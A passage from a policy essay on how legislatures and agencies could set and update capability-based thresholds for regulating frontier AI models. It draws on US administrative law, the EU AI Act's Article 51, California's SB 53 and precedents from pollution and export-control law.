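Under current doctrine, Congress can delegate such decisions only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, however, Justice Gorsuch argued for a stricter test, under which Congress makes all the relevant policy decisions and agencies only fill in details. If the Court adopted that test, the safest division would be for Congress to write the cut levels into the statute and let the agency build the curve. The cut levels set how much support a duty needs, which is the main policy choice in a graded threshold.

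Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of an agency that has power to set "technical conditions" and uses a compute threshold for ten years. If the agency then switched to a capability threshold to cover a new type of system, a court might rule that Congress hadn't clearly authorised the switch. A statute should therefore mention capability measures from the start, even if the agency isn't ready to use them.

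Procedure can also slow the agency down. It normally has to publish a proposal and respond to comments, which takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten or waive these steps by statute, and agencies can skip some of them for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China.

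Delay affects a graded threshold less than a fixed score. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, it would rise 21 points during an 18-month rulemaking, and a fixed score could be far out of date when it took effect. A trigger defined as a gain over the last fully assessed model rises as models improve. The agency would mainly need a quick procedure for naming new reference models and converting the curve when the index changes. It could reserve the full procedure for changes to the curve or the cut levels.

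### What the EU's law already allows

The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the article's thresholds, and to supplement its benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it makes under a power in the main law. A capability index could plausibly count as an indicator of "high-impact capabilities", and the Commission could use a panel to help it choose one threshold on that index.

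Several cut levels would be harder to fit into the Act. Article 51 sorts general-purpose models into those with systemic risk and those without, and the Act attaches its extra duties to the first group. Delegated acts can amend only non-essential elements of a law. A new set of duties for each level would almost certainly go beyond that, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act itself.

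A power to update also doesn't guarantee updates. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that ranked a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The July text still has the original figure of 10^25 operations.

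California's arrangement is weaker because its Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold but can't adopt one. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, after considering international standards and comments from academics, industry and others. The first report is due in 2027.

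### What the statute should contain

Arnold and Bernardo, who wrote their comments for the group behind California's report on AI policy, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI law. They identify three worries about it: unpredictable changes, agencies that extend their own powers, and agencies that lack expertise. Applied to a graded threshold, their remedies suggest a statute along these lines:

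1. **A purpose and a limit.** The clause exists to identify models for which earlier safety findings may be out of date, and the agency may not use it for anything else. Arnold and Bernardo's own sample of such a clause covers models that "materially and substantially" increase a risk, so even the limit can contain a vague word.
2. **A published method.** The agency announces the index, the criteria for raters, the formula and the pooling method before the panel meets.
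3. **Reasons and consultation.** It publishes the answers with a draft curve, takes comments, and explains its choice of cut levels if the statute leaves them open.
4. **Appeal.** A developer can dispute its model's measured gain before an independent body, and can challenge the curve in court. It can also apply for an exemption, for example if months of use show that the model hasn't contributed to the risk.
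5. **Scheduled revision.** The agency reviews the curve every year, and sooner if the index stops distinguishing between the leading models.
6. **A fallback.** A compute threshold applies until the first curve is ready. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a placeholder of this kind while the Commerce Department worked on a fuller definition.

Developers would probably use the first appeal route in the fourth item most, because a developer close to a trigger has more to gain from disputing half a point of measurement than from challenging the whole method.

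### Precedents for expert-built scales

American pollution law has a fairly close precedent for an expert-built scale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores contaminated sites from 0 to 100 on its Hazard Ranking System, which combines ratings for the likelihood of a release, the nature of the waste, and the people and environments at risk. A site that scores 28.50 or more qualifies for the national priorities list, and so for federally funded long-term clean-up. EPA chose 28.50 because it would produce an initial list of at least 400 sites, as Congress wanted, and said that the figure didn't mark a threshold of risk.

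A federal appeals court upheld the system in 1985. The following year, Congress told EPA to make the scores reflect relative risk more accurately, and the court later overturned several individual listings because the evidence for the sites' scores was too weak. Courts might treat an AI regulator similarly, accepting a scale built on judgement and a cutoff chosen for policy reasons while still examining closely how the agency scored one company's model.

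Export controls show that an agency needs the power to change a threshold's number and may also need to replace the measure it uses. In the 1990s, the United States defined "supercomputer" by theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

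The EU revises its export control list every year by delegated act. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, the November 2026 edition added data-centre chips that have a processing score of at least 1,600 and pass a test of performance per square millimetre, and it relaxed several thresholds for industrial goods. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have two months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by two more. Changes must also reflect commitments member states have already accepted, which limits how far the Commission can go on its own. Many of those commitments come from international groups that decide by consensus, and Russia reportedly used its place in one of them to block controls on new technologies. The regulator should therefore be able to adopt a curve without the rating panel's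 unanimous agreement.

Another precedent, the US Toxic Substances Control Act, avoids measuring the size of a change. It restricts "new" chemicals, defined as any substance missing from EPA's list of known ones. An AI regulator could similarly keep a list of models whose risks it understands, but it would still have to decide how much a model can differ from a listed one before it needs its own entry.

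These precedents support basing a legal duty on a constructed scale and revising it regularly. They offer less help with defending a membership function, because none of these agencies used fuzzy sets or derived its cutoff from a curve of expert judgements about a word. The first agency to publish a membership function should expect a court to examine it with little case law to go on.

### Three rival thresholds

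The alternatives to a graded threshold are a compute line, a single sharp line on a capability test, and designation by an official:

| | Clarity beforehand | Accuracy | Cost | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | High, even before training | Low and falling as methods improve | Low | Compute is hard to fake, but developers can switch to methods that need less training |
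| Sharp capability line | High after testing, except near the line | As good as the test | Moderate | Weak near the line |
| Official designation | Low until the official decides | Potentially high for unusual models | High for each case | Hard to game, easier to lobby |
| Graded threshold | High after testing, except near each trigger | As good as the test | Highest to set up | Less to gain near each trigger, but more triggers |

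A compute threshold is much clearer and cheaper to apply than a capability index. Arnold and Bernardo point out that developers' compute budgets typically differ by orders of magnitude, so most know whether the threshold covers them. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that California's threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety limits) than similar American models. A capability index might also miss that weakness, because it measures what a model can do, not how well it resists misuse.

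Designation is best for unforeseen cases that no formula covers. An official who learns that a small model can do something dangerous can act immediately. The drawback is that developers depend on the official's judgement, and a new government can change the threshold even if the technology has stayed the same.

A graded threshold and a sharp capability line differ less than they seem to. Both use the same index, so neither is more accurate about the model. A regulator could use the whole expert procedure to place one line, at the gain where the pooled curve reaches 0.5. That line would still reflect how experts use the word, and it would avoid the legal trouble with low cut levels. But measurement errors would have larger consequences than under a graded threshold, and the incentive to stop just below the line would be stronger.

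For a first law, the single line at 0.5 is probably the better choice, with a compute threshold to decide which models need testing and a limited power of designation for exceptions. Article 51 already combines all three, though without a number for the capability test. Arnold and Bernardo also favour using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. A legislature could add graded duties later, once the regulator knows how large the measurement errors are and how many models fall near the line.

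### When an error could be catastrophic

Grading makes most sense when half a duty gives roughly half the protection. Some safeguards protect very little unless they are applied in full. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, guarding its files on only half the servers would achieve very little, because a thief needs just one copy. Safeguards like this should apply in full once a model crosses a single threshold.

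The cutoff also has to be low. The cost rule described earlier sets it at about 0.1 per cent if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. With a trigger of 6.75 points, a standard error of 1.5 and normally distributed errors, the regulator would have to act once the measured gain reached about 2.1 points. That is roughly the average gain of a record-setting model, so about half of these models might face the strictest duties because of a general score that provides little information about biology.

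A sharp threshold on the dangerous ability itself would be much better targeted. The regulator could test whether a model can complete the specific steps that stop most attackers, and require full safeguards as soon as it can't rule this out. It would also be harder to bargain over, because a company under commercial pressure couldn't offer 80 per cent compliance in return for an earlier release.

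A regulator can draw a sharp line even when the term it uses is vague. "Significant help" in making a weapon has borderline cases, and a panel could map them in the way described for "substantially more capable". The regulator would then place the line near the lower end of the borderline band, where the most generous raters begin to say the help might be significant, and impose the full duty from that point upward.
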